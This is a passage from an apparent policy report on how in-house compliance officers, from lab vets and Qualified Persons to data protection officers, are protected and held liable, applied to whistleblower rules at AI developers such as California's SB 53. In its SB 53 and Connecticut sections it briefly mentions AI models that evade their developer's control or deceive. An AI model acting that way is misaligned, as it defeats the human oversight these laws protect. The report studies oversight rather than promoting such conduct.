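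The internal bodies may not have the capacity for a larger role. *Strengthening leading practice in the animals in science sector* (2026), by the Animals in Science Committee, which advises the Home Office, examines how better methods spread between laboratories. Of those who responded to the committee's call for evidence, 87 percent thought the culture around such improvements needed to be better. They often complained that roles were unclear and that review bodies had too much work and too little time. People who answer such calls tend to be those with complaints, so the percentage may be too high. But *Strengthening AWERBs* (Muscat and Hawkins, 2025) describes a meeting of about 70 people that was also about workload.

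The committee also found that laboratories had no regulatory incentive to do more than the minimum. Its main example is mouse handling. In 2010 a researcher showed that picking mice up by the tail makes them very anxious, and that using a tunnel or an open hand causes much less anxiety. By January 2026 the regulator had still not made the gentler method its expected standard. A named vet who wants staff to change can show them the research, but cannot tell them that the regulator insists on the gentler method. A veto would let her force the change, but each vet would then be setting the standard for one laboratory. The committee has a better proposal. It would review the evidence for a new method and recommend a deadline for adopting it, and the regulator would then expect every laboratory to comply unless there was a good reason not to.

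The committee left the review bodies to a separate inquiry, *Strengthening the functioning of AWERBs*. The Animals in Science Committee took evidence for that inquiry until August 5, 2026.

### Advice or a veto

An employer can overrule an officer who only gives advice, but not one who has a veto. If the officer does nothing, an experiment that needs the officer's signature does not start, but one already under way continues. To stop it, the officer has to step in, probably in front of the colleagues whose work will be ruined. Officers under pressure should find it easier to withhold a signature than to order a stop, so requiring a signature is the better safeguard wherever there is time to ask for one.

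The main objection to a veto is that it gives the employer more reason to choose a compliant officer. In an invented example, a laboratory plans 100 experiments a year and has two candidates for the post. The strict one would object to ten experiments and the easygoing one to two. Each cancelled experiment costs the laboratory £20,000. The strict candidate would bring benefits worth £100,000 a year through better science and a better reputation.

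If the officer can only advise and managers follow half the advice, the strict candidate stops five experiments and the easygoing one stops one. The strict candidate's four extra stoppages cost the laboratory £80,000, which is less than the £100,000 she brings in, so it hires her. With a veto, she would stop ten experiments and her rival two. Her eight extra stoppages would cost £160,000, so the laboratory would hire the rival, and the veto would reduce the number of experiments stopped from five to two.

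This is a serious objection, but it applies only to laboratories that would otherwise have hired the strict candidate. If a laboratory was going to hire the easygoing one anyway, the veto raises the number of experiments stopped from one to two. Limiting officers to advice doesn't remove the employer's incentive to hire the easygoing candidate, since the strict one still costs £80,000 more. Envigo's executives kept a weak vet mainly to avoid looking for a new one.

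A regulator that grants a veto should not leave the appointment entirely to the employer. In the example, a regulator that could recognise and reject the easygoing candidate would see ten experiments stopped instead of two. Recognising her is difficult, however, because both candidates may have excellent qualifications. The American committees offer a partial alternative by sharing the veto among several people, at least one of whom has no other tie to the institution. An employer then has to find several compliant people instead of one, though a single outsider on a committee of five is easy to outvote.

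A veto also leaves a record that a regulator can use. If one welfare officer has approved every study plan for three years while officers at similar laboratories refuse one in twenty, an inspector has reason to read some of those plans. The explanation may be innocent, since a good officer often gets researchers to fix a plan before they submit it.

Researchers may also come to treat welfare as the officer's problem once the officer can stop their work. Pernell and colleagues suspected that bank managers similarly came to treat risk as the chief risk officer's problem after one was appointed. British law guards against this in animal research by keeping the researcher primarily responsible for the animals in an experiment.

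A veto is safest where the question is narrow. A vet can usually tell by examining an animal whether it is suffering more than the licence allows, and the courtroom studies suggest that experts favour their employer less when a fault is plain. Whether a project's likely benefits justify the harm is a much more open question, which is a good reason for Britain to leave that decision to the Home Office.

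A mistaken veto can also do harm, because the animals already used in the experiment may have suffered for nothing. Where an animal can safely wait, the vet could instead order a temporary halt, which the laboratory could appeal to an inspector the same day. That would also weaken the employer's reason to prefer a compliant officer. If quick appeals halved the average cost of a stopped experiment to £10,000, the strict candidate's extra cost under a veto would fall back to £80,000, and the laboratory would hire her after all. But the British regulator had only four inspectors working on compliance at the end of 2024, for 134 establishments, so it would need more staff before it could promise to decide appeals that quickly.

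## Personal liability and sign-off: officers in medicine

A veto is little use if the officer is too afraid of the employer to use it. Medical regulation tries to counter that fear by making a named person answerable for a decision, and that person can lose their career over a false signature.

### What a Qualified Person signs for

The Qualified Person role dates from 1975. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, and the British and EU versions remain similar. The EU's medicines directive requires candidates to complete a university course, normally of at least four years, in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology. They usually also need two years' practical experience at a licensed manufacturer.

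In Britain, three professional bodies assess candidates for the role of Qualified Person on the regulators' behalf, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The RSC Register of Eligible Qualified Persons* (2022). The bodies share a code, the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2025), which requires formal training when a Qualified Person's job changes significantly, for example because the factory starts making a new type of product. Qualified Persons must refuse to certify products they do not know enough about.

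Under the European Commission guidance, the Qualified Person must personally ensure that the manufacturer's licence permits certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements and that the certificate goes into the register. These three checks are largely formal. The Qualified Person is also responsible for 21 other points, but other people may do the work. These points include the origin of the ingredients, the test results on the finished product, the training of staff and any complaint that might affect the batch.

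At a large factory, a Qualified Person mostly certifies her colleagues' work. The guidance allows this if she has ongoing reason to trust the factory's quality system.

She also has some discretion when something unexpected happens during manufacture. If the batch still meets its registered specifications, she may certify it after a thorough investigation, provided she concludes that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. For example, if a mixing tank ran three degrees too warm for an hour but the samples test normal, she has to judge whether the heat might have shortened the medicine's shelf life. An unconscious bias towards her employer could affect that judgement.

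### Refusal and punishment

If the Qualified Person refuses to sign, the batch stays at the factory or in quarantine at another approved site. But the rules require a certificate from a Qualified Person, and a large manufacturer may have several. Under the British code, those who disagree should discuss the matter and, if that fails, take it to senior management. The code also lists contacting a professional body or the regulator as an option for a worried Qualified Person. It does not make one person's refusal binding on the others, so a manager could look for another Qualified Person who will sign.

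Under the code, Qualified Persons who face undue pressure should bring the code to senior managers' attention. If that does not work, they can get confidential advice from an experienced colleague elsewhere. They should preferably tell their employer first, which a frightened employee may not want to do.

A Qualified Person who certifies a batch without the necessary checks, even unintentionally, counts as having committed professional misconduct. The professional body can strike them off its register, and the regulator can remove their name from any manufacturer's licence and suspend them as soon as proceedings begin. A British regulation, *Requirements as to qualified persons* (2019), also lets the regulator bar someone who does the job inadequately, after giving that person and the company a chance to respond. The manufacturer must notify the regulator before it changes its Qualified Person.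 This is earlier than the FCA is told about a departing compliance head, though the regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to give a reason.

A veterinary case shows how harshly a profession can punish false certificates. The vet was an "official veterinarian", who signed export certificates on the government's behalf. According to the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons' disciplinary decision, he certified consignments of cooked beef and animal feed that he had not inspected. He also falsely certified that live birds came from a country with no recorded cases of a dangerous form of avian influenza in the previous 12 months. The disciplinary committee found repeated dishonesty and struck him off, Vet Times' *Vet struck off for certificate failings* reports.

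Criminal cases appear to be rarer. *Disgraced company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data*, a press release from the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, describes the country's first successful prosecution of a manufacturer for knowingly using false data to obtain a licence to sell a medicine. Kamlesh Vaghjiani, a director of the drug maker Kappin, admitted falsifying data about a medicine's shelf life. He received concurrent sentences of eight and seven months, both suspended.

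Vaghjiani's offence concerned a licence application, not a batch certificate. He was the company's quality assurance manager as well as a director, according to P3pharmacy's *‘Disgraced’ pharma director convicted after lying to obtain MHRA licence*. Like Equitable Life's chief executive, he held both a senior management post and one that should have acted as a check on management. British law still lets a manufacturer's licence holder act as its own Qualified Person if suitably qualified. Under the code, people who combine roles in small companies should avoid conflicts of interest, but it is hard to see how an owner could.

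If prosecution is this rare, removal from the professional register is probably the more credible threat. The register of certificates strengthens that threat because it links each batch to one person and remains open to inspectors for at least five years. In the reporting condition, this raises the chance of discovery as well as the penalty.

### Radiation, devices and human tissue

An American hospital that uses radioactive material needs a radiation safety officer, whose name appears on its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires management to appoint the officer, who must agree in writing to be responsible for carrying out the programme. The hospital must give the officer enough authority, time and resources to identify problems, stop unsafe operations and verify that staff have corrected them. An overworked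 officer can therefore point to a duty that the hospital has broken. CustomsMobile's *10 CFR 35.2024* (2002) requires both management and the officer to sign the records.

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This person must ensure that the company checks its devices before release, keeps its technical documents up to date and reports safety problems. They must not be disadvantaged within the company for doing the job properly. This rule addresses retaliation, but it would not help someone who has too little time to do the job.

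British hospitals that carry out post-mortem examinations must have a "designated individual" under the Human Tissue Act 2004. This is usually someone who already has another job at the hospital. The regulator, the Human Tissue Authority (HTA), licenses and inspects the mortuary.

| Post | What the officer answers for | What the rules require of the employer |
|---|---|---|
| UK Qualified Person | Each batch the officer certifies | Staff, premises and equipment for the officer's duties |
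| US radiation safety officer | The radiation protection programme | Authority, time and resources, including authority to stop unsafe work |
| EU device compliance person | Checks before release, technical documents and safety reports | No disadvantage for doing the job properly |
| UK designated individual | Suitable staff and practices, and compliance with the licence | Mainly paying fees and following the regulator's directions |

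The designated individual has the widest responsibility in the table, but the employer owes this officer the least.

### The mortuary at Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells

Between 2005 and 2020 David Fuller, an electrical maintenance supervisor, sexually abused the bodies of more than 100 women and girls in two hospital mortuaries in Kent. Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust, the public body that ran the hospitals, never suspected him. Police discovered the abuse when they searched his home after arresting him for two murders in 1987. The *Phase 1 Report* (2023) of the government-commissioned Fuller Inquiry drew on evidence from 200 witnesses. For most of the years of abuse, the trust had a designated individual who was legally responsible for standards in the mortuary.

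Graham Russell, a pathologist who also led the pathology service, was the first to hold the role. He told the inquiry that it took far more time than he had expected and that he did not control everything he had to answer for. In 2009 the HTA investigated after the mortuary released the wrong child's body and post-mortem tissue was stored on unlicensed premises. It found that Russell had failed in his legal duty to secure suitable practices. It also noted that the mortuary's manager was overstretched and that Russell needed more support.

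Russell then told two executives that he would stay only if they fully backed the plan to put things right. He also wanted the next mortuary manager to work at Kent and Sussex Hospital, where the post-mortems took place and no manager was based, but the trust put the new manager at Maidstone. Meanwhile, an outside review had found "serious internal problems" in the mortuary service, but the trust's board never discussed the review.

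Russell gave up the role in 2010. His successor, Nigel Leftley, recalled Russell telling him not to touch the role with a barge pole, and said he was pushed into it because nobody else would take it. Leftley already managed about 450 staff in more than 15 departments. The HTA judged him suitable because his management post gave him the authority to make changes. But he told the inquiry that he did not feel able to influence whether the mortuary met the required standards. He left the role after about seven months.

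By April 2011 none of the consultants who carried out post-mortems would take the post, because of the burden and the risk to their reputations. The medical director held it briefly. By then the trust considered the mortuary unsafe and was losing money on it. It gave up its licence and used the premises only to store bodies. Storage alone needed no licence, so the HTA had no reason to inspect.

The trust regained a licence in 2014 for its new hospital at Tunbridge Wells. The new designated individual, Dominic Chambers, was a pathologist based at Maidstone who attended about once a week. He regarded the role as oversight rather than management, and he wrongly believed that he shared his legal responsibilities with the chief executive. From 2016 the mortuary's manager was a laboratory scientist who also ran other departments. He seldom visited and relied on the lead technician to manage the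 staff, which the lead technician did not think was his job.

In 2018 the HTA recorded major shortfalls in refrigerated storage and security cameras at Maidstone. HTA rules gave the trust no more than two months to correct such problems. The trust resolved the camera problem in May 2020 and the storage problem that November. Chambers said he generally needed an adverse HTA finding before the trust would pay for anything. This time even a finding was not enough, and by the time he went to the chief executive, the request had missed the funding rounds.

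Chambers and the mortuary manager told the inquiry that Fuller himself had explained the fridge temperatures to the inspectors during that 2018 visit. One inspector could not recall speaking to maintenance staff. Fuller had an access card in his own name, the mortuary staff trusted him, and nobody regularly reviewed the card records. He committed just over half of his offences between 2018 and his arrest in December 2020.

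### Independence and capacity

In these failures, the designated individuals lacked the capacity to find problems and get them fixed. They had too little time to look, did not fully understand their legal duties, and could not persuade the trust to spend money. Retaliation played little part. Independence affects whether officers report what they find, so protecting it would have done little for officers who were rarely there.

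The chance that a regulator hears of a problem is the chance that the officer notices it multiplied by the chance that she then reports it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer who visits once a week notices 10 percent of serious problems and reports 80 percent of those, so the regulator hears of 8 percent. Perfect protection from retaliation would raise this to only 10 percent, while giving her enough time to notice half the problems would raise it to 40 percent. At Boeing, protection from retaliation was the higher priority, because the company's representatives noticed important problems and did not pass them on.

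A designated individual with more time might still have missed Fuller, who had legitimate reasons to be in the mortuary and usually offended when he was unlikely to be disturbed. But an officer who regularly read the card records might have asked why a maintenance supervisor went in so often.

The HTA could also have tested Leftley's capacity more thoroughly before it accepted him. His job title suggested that he had authority, but the HTA would have learned more by asking how many hours a week he had for the role and what he could spend or change without someone else's approval.

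The inquiry's second phase, which looked at the rest of England, recommended that hospital trusts give designated individuals enough time and resources, make sure that chief executives understand the role, and let the designated individual attend the meetings where problems can be raised with more senior people. The UK government accepted these recommendations in principle in its *Interim update on government progress in responding to the Fuller inquiry* (2025). In a later statement, ministers accepted most of the inquiry's recommendations in full, according to *Fuller Inquiry government update on funeral sector regulation* by SAIF, a funeral directors' trade body.

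### Does personal liability protect an officer?

The argument for liability is that it gives an officer an acceptable reason to refuse. A Qualified Person under pressure can tell her manager that she would lose her registration if she signed, without accusing anyone of dishonesty. A manager who believes her has less reason to see the refusal as disloyal. In the reporting condition, liability would therefore make retaliation less likely, as well as giving her more to lose by giving in.

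An employer also cannot easily offset the threat of losing professional registration. A company can promise to pay an officer's fines, and the British code tells Qualified Persons to insure themselves, but neither would restore a lost registration. An officer who loses her registration cannot simply do the same work for a competitor.

This argument is fairly convincing for Qualified Persons, because they are liable for a decision they control. But a designated individual is responsible for the daily running of a whole mortuary, including locks, fridges and staffing that depend on other people's budgets. Russell had no single certificate to withhold, so he threatened to resign. The trust did not give him the manager he wanted, found a reluctant replacement, and gave up the licence the next year.

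Liability without control also makes it easy to blame the wrong person. In 2009 the HTA found that Russell had breached a duty, although it knew that the mortuary needed more management. Executives who could have provided it had less to fear. According to Patient Safety Learning's *'Confusion' over mortuary oversight still 'widespread' four years after necrophilia scandal*, the inquiry's final report found that many chief executives did not know they might be criminally liable.

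According to Funeral Notices' *Fuller Inquiry new mortuary standards are on the horizon for funeral directors*, the inquiry wants Parliament to change the Human Tissue Act so that the organisation holding the licence must ensure it has a suitable designated individual, premises and staff. This is sensible because the organisation controls the money. The individual should keep a duty to report what she finds and to ask in writing for what she needs. If the organisation refused to pay, her request would show who had made the decision.

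The refusals in 2011 are good evidence that liability can drive capable people away, though they come from one troubled trust, and the same pathologists might have accepted the role at a well-run hospital. Skilled candidates make fewer mistakes, but that gives them little reason to fear liability less when most of the risk comes from other people's mistakes, as it did here. Plans to license AI engineers could meet the same difficulty, since large teams build AI systems.

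Officers who do accept the risk may become too cautious. Suppose the overheated batch has a 1 percent chance of being substandard, and certifying a bad batch would cost the Qualified Person £500,000 in lost earnings. Her expected loss from signing is £5,000. If her employer cannot punish her for refusing, she loses nothing by refusing, even when the medicine is scarce and patients would be better off taking the small risk. Pressure from her employer pushes her towards signing, but the two pressures would balance at the right decision only by luck. A second opinion from an experienced Qualified Person at another company would be a better corrective, because that person has no stake in the batch.

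An officer who fears blame also has a reason to collect documents showing that somebody else made each check. Some of these documents are useful, for example to an investigator tracing a bad batch. But they can be in good order even when the work is done badly. In 2019 assessors from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, reported excellent processes in the Tunbridge Wells mortuary, where staff regularly left bodies unrefrigerated overnight. The Fuller Inquiry found that the Human Tissue Authority, too, had concentrated on whether policies existed rather than whether staff followed them. The inquiry did not trace either problem to fear of liability. Still, heavier liability would probably produce more of the kind of documents that reassured both sets of inspectors.

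## Reporting lines and protection from retaliation

An officer can be personally liable for a decision and still have nobody to turn to when her employer ignores her. In principle, she can report the problem to management, the board or the regulator. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, add a last resort, telling the public, usually through the press. The law may forbid, allow or require each of these steps. Managers and directors can fix a problem fastest, but they may also have caused it. A regulator has less reason to protect the firm, but an officer who goes to one risks her standing with everyone she works with.

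### Data protection officers in the EU

EU law covers this stage in unusual detail for data protection officers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires most public bodies to appoint one. It also requires this of organisations whose main business involves monitoring people, or handling sensitive data such as health records, on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance and is the contact for the national data protection authority.

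Article 38 of the GDPR forbids the employer to instruct the data protection officer on how to carry out her tasks, or to dismiss or penalise her for doing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. She may have other duties if they do not create a conflict of interests. An organisation that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

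The ban on penalties covers subtle forms of retaliation. In guidance adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities gave a delayed promotion as an example and said that a threat alone counts as a penalty.

The officer may consult the authority on any matter, and according to the guidance her duty of confidentiality does not prevent this. But the GDPR does not require her to report her employer's violations. The organisation itself has to notify the authority if a data breach puts people at risk, normally within 72 hours. She also cannot stop the organisation from using data unlawfully. The guidance recommends that managers who reject her advice record their reasons, which gives inspectors a record they can check.

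An employer can get around a ban on dismissing an officer for doing her job by giving another reason. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, who also led its legal team, less than six months after appointing her. The company said it was reorganising and would outsource both functions. German law requires "just cause" to dismiss such an officer, even if the reason has nothing to do with data protection, and the courts held that a reorganisation was not enough. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries may give officers this extra protection, provided it does not undermine the GDPR's aims, as it would if it kept in post an officer who was no longer qualified or did not do the job properly.

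The German rule is better for an honest officer than the EU rule alone because she does not have to prove why her employer wanted to remove her. But it also makes a mediocre officer harder to remove. The court's condition should deal with the worst cases.

The second ruling, X-FAB Dresden (2023), concerned a data protection officer who also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed him from the data protection post in 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority. The Court of Justice held that an officer's duties conflict if the other job involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because officers would then be checking their own decisions. It left the facts to the German courts, and the Federal Labour Court decided that the two posts were normally incompatible.

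That test would have barred Equitable Life's chief executive from also serving as its actuary. Regulators have applied it to similar cases in data protection. In 2022 Berlin's authority announced a fine of €525,000 against part of an online retail group because its data protection officer also managed two companies that processed data for it. But a works council chair is one of the few employees whom German law already protects well against management, so the rule on conflicts can also remove someone unusually independent of the employer.

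The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would change parts of the GDPR but not its rules on the independence of data protection officers.

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities asked organisations and their data protection officers how the role worked in practice. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, published the results in January 2024, based on more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the skills and resources they needed and received no instructions on how to do their work. But the authorities also found some officers who had too few resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management.

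There is some reason to doubt the reassuring answers that most respondents gave. An officer who told her authority that she received instructions would have been reporting her employer for an offence that carries a fine, and employers themselves answered some of the questionnaires. The results are therefore better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

### Compliance officers at the largest platforms

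The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar model to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must have a compliance function independent of its operations, with enough authority and resources. The head of compliance must be a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body, and the company must give the European Commission that person's name and contact details.

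These officers have a broader job than data protection officers. They must make sure the company identifies the serious risks its service creates, such as harm to children or elections, and takes reasonable measures against them. They also organise the yearly outside audit and cooperate with the Commission. The head of compliance may warn the management body about risks and violations, but the Act does not expressly require the head to give the Commission the same warning.

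The company cannot remove the head of compliance without the management body's approval. Unlike the American rule for mutual funds, the Act does not require independent directors to consent. A platform's management body may consist largely of executives whose products the head of compliance has criticised.

### Who may report a danger at an AI developer

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Staff at AI developers had little specific protection at the time. The employees complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

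One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk shares worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to raise concerns. After press coverage, OpenAI promised that former staff would keep their shares and dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements.

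Shares on this scale make the reporting condition harder to meet. Even a 10 percent chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $200,000, well above the $120,000 that kept the hypothetical engineer silent.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, addresses part of the problem. It mainly covers developers' published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it also gives new rights to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a critical safety incident. Such incidents include deaths caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, and harm after someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

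A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. She may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

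- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

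It is not yet clear how many people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, and a narrow one only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model can help to make a pathogen, and a product manager sees the alarming results at a meeting. The researcher is almost certainly covered, but the manager probably is not, in which case SB 53 gives the manager no right to report the danger itself. But if the manager thinks the company has published a false account of the results, California's general whistleblower law protects her, because a materially false statement about catastrophic risk usually violates SB 53.

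Earlier drafts would have protected contractors and board members too. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators removed them in the first days of September 2025, although contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. Outside evaluators, who test models under contract, also lost protection late in the drafting. They have less to fear from any one developer than its employees do, but a confidentiality agreement can still stop them from speaking out.

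The danger must also fit the definition. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls short, whereas New York's general law protects someone who reports a danger that seriously threatens even one person. A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out does not count, however large. To be sure she is protected, an employee would have to estimate the number of deaths and work out how they would happen. This is hard to do with a new technology, and many employees will probably wait for better evidence.

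SB 53 would probably not have given Kokotajlo what he wanted. It bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, but it does not expressly protect public criticism.

### What an employee can do about retaliation

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If she wins, the court can also make the company pay her legal fees.

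Shifting the burden of proof is probably the most valuable of these measures, because an employer can nearly always find another explanation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for misconduct, which she denies, and that the dismissal had no connection with her objections. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost no one in her position can prove retaliation. SB 53 would make retaliation easier to prove, but only for reports it covers, and harm to children from a chatbot would seldom meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

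The temporary remedy matters because these cases are slow. Wilson and colleagues report that federal officials took nearly four years to investigate one Boeing whistleblower's complaint of retaliation. An AI researcher who won her job back after four years would return to a field that had changed considerably in her absence.

Lawyers disagree about whether covered employees can claim damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that they can, and the Institute for Law & AI agrees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts more litigation as a result. The new section mentions lawyers' fees and court orders but not damages, and it preserves remedies available under other laws.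 The uncertainty is therefore greatest for an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, because the general whistleblower law does not cover her.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. This is 0.5% of the value of the shares Kokotajlo put at risk, and far below the €10 million a European company risks for penalising its data protection officer. A lawsuit and bad publicity are much more likely to deter a large developer.

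SB 53 also lets an employee use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but its ban on retaliation protects her only if she also has "reasonable cause" for that belief. An employee who was honestly wrong and had thin evidence could lose both her anonymity and her protection. The law does not expressly forbid a company to look for the author of an anonymous report, and finding her would not be hard if only ten people had seen the test result she reported.

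### Connecticut and Congress

The Connecticut General Assembly adopted a weaker version of these rules in *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to create an anonymous channel for covered employees to report catastrophic risks. Developers must give employees who report "reasonable updates" and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

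Since October 2026, Connecticut's Act has forbidden a developer to have a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation, whereas California forbids the retaliation itself. A company might therefore argue that a manager who punished someone without any such policy did not break this section of Connecticut's Act. The Act also names no outside body to which a covered employee may report a danger that breaks no law. The Attorney General can seek court orders and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

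Another difference, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), is that a model's evasion of human control does not count as a catastrophic risk in Connecticut. An engineer who works to prevent loss of control is a covered employee there, but she could not use the reporting channel for that danger alone. She would have to show, for example, that the model might also attack computer systems. The Connecticut business group CBIA argued in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the state's employees already had strong protection, and it worked with lawmakers to narrow the new rules.

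The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further than either state's law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

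The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they worked on safety. They could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. According to AIWI, the bill would also override confidentiality agreements, keep claims out of forced arbitration, and provide double back pay. Double back pay would help someone on an ordinary salary, but for many AI staff most of the potential loss is in shares.

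Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, is part of a package that would replace state safety laws for frontier models with federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 53's protections might survive because they are part of California's employment law, but the rules for developers that employees can now report violations of might not.

### Who carries the burden of warning

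The main criticism of SB 53 is that it makes individuals do what companies should have to do. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. If it discovers a new danger afterwards, it does not have to tell the state until harm has occurred, except for one category of incident involving a deceptive model. An employee who thinks the public should know sooner has to risk her career to disclose the danger herself.

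An employee may also doubt that anyone will act on her report. In an AIWI survey of staff at frontier developers, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who distrust the authorities may have been more likely to answer, but the doubt is reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, so the state is least equipped to handle the reports that SB 53 newly protects.

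Ganz and Koch partly answer their own criticism. They think California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' risk summaries, could demand detailed reports and so move the work back to the developers. They add that the Attorney General's office has announced it will hire an AI expert. The text of SB 53 gives only modest support to the idea that the Office of Emergency Services could demand detailed reports. It requires that office to set up a way to submit the summaries, but it leaves developers to write their own frameworks and lets them propose their own schedule for reporting risks from internal use.

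SB 53 already makes individual reports safer by placing some duties on companies. Because a developer must follow its own framework and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, an employee can often report a broken rule instead of proving a danger. Legislators could extend this by requiring developers to tell the state promptly about any specific and substantial danger they discover. Concealing such a danger would then be a violation, and the general whistleblower law would protect any employee who reported the concealment, including a product manager.

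### A right or a duty to report

SB 53 gives covered employees a protected right to report, but does not require them to do so. A duty to report would also penalise those who stay silent. British money laundering reporting officers have such a duty under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. If a colleague's report gives such an officer grounds to suspect money laundering, the officer must tell the National Crime Agency or face up to five years in prison.

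| Post | Reporting inside the firm | Reporting to the authorities | If the officer stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection officer | Required, to top management | Allowed | No personal penalty under the GDPR |
| Head of compliance under the Digital Services Act | Required, to the management body | Must cooperate, with no express duty to report violations | No personal penalty under the Act |
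| Covered employee in California | Allowed | Allowed | No penalty under SB 53 |
| UK money laundering reporting officer | Receives colleagues' reports | Required | Possible prosecution |

Making reporting a duty changes what an employer can infer from it. When a covered employee exercises a right to report that most of her colleagues don't use, her managers may conclude that she is disloyal. When a money laundering officer reports a client, her managers learn only that there were grounds for suspicion, because any honest person in the post would have done the same. If a manager asks her to wait, she can also say that she has no choice, as a Qualified Person can when refusing to sign.

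Most of the benefit probably comes from this. In the invented example, the engineer decided to report when the chance of retaliation was lower, but not when the penalty was doubled. A duty that made reports routine could lower that chance even if prosecutors rarely enforced it.

The British duty also applies where the officer had "reasonable grounds" for suspicion but suspected nothing. A right to report does not help an officer whose loyalty to the firm has stopped her from seeing a problem. This objective test gives her a reason to look again, although it may punish honest mistakes.

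A duty to report also has drawbacks. British firms send the National Crime Agency more than 800,000 reports of suspicious activity a year, and the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, found in 2019 that many were of poor quality because people reported to protect themselves. An attorney general's office with one AI expert could not handle even 800 reports a year. Colleagues may also tell an officer less if they know she has to pass on what they say.

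Legislators who require employees to report safety problems should protect them from retaliation just as they would if reporting were optional. Otherwise, an employer might argue that an officer who was obliged to report was only doing her job and was not a whistleblower. California's general whistleblower law rules out this argument by protecting reports whether or not they are part of the employee's duties, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) explains. SB 53's whistleblower section lacks that wording, but it defines covered employees by their safety work, so it would make little sense to exclude what they learn from that work.

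The hardest part is deciding what should trigger an officer's duty to report to the regulator. An officer who had to report every "substantial danger" would still have to judge what was substantial, and could persuade herself that nothing was. She would have much less room to do that if she had to tell the regulator whenever management overruled her written objection to a release. This rule would also produce few reports, and each would already contain her reasons for objecting. She could still avoid reporting by never objecting in writing, so the regulator would need some other way to find out what she had missed.

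## How a regulator can check in-house findings

A regulator can find out what an in-house officer has missed by having a second inspector repeat a sample of the officer's inspections, a practice called back-checking. If the regulator picks the sample at random, its error rate is an estimate of the error rate in all of the officer's work.

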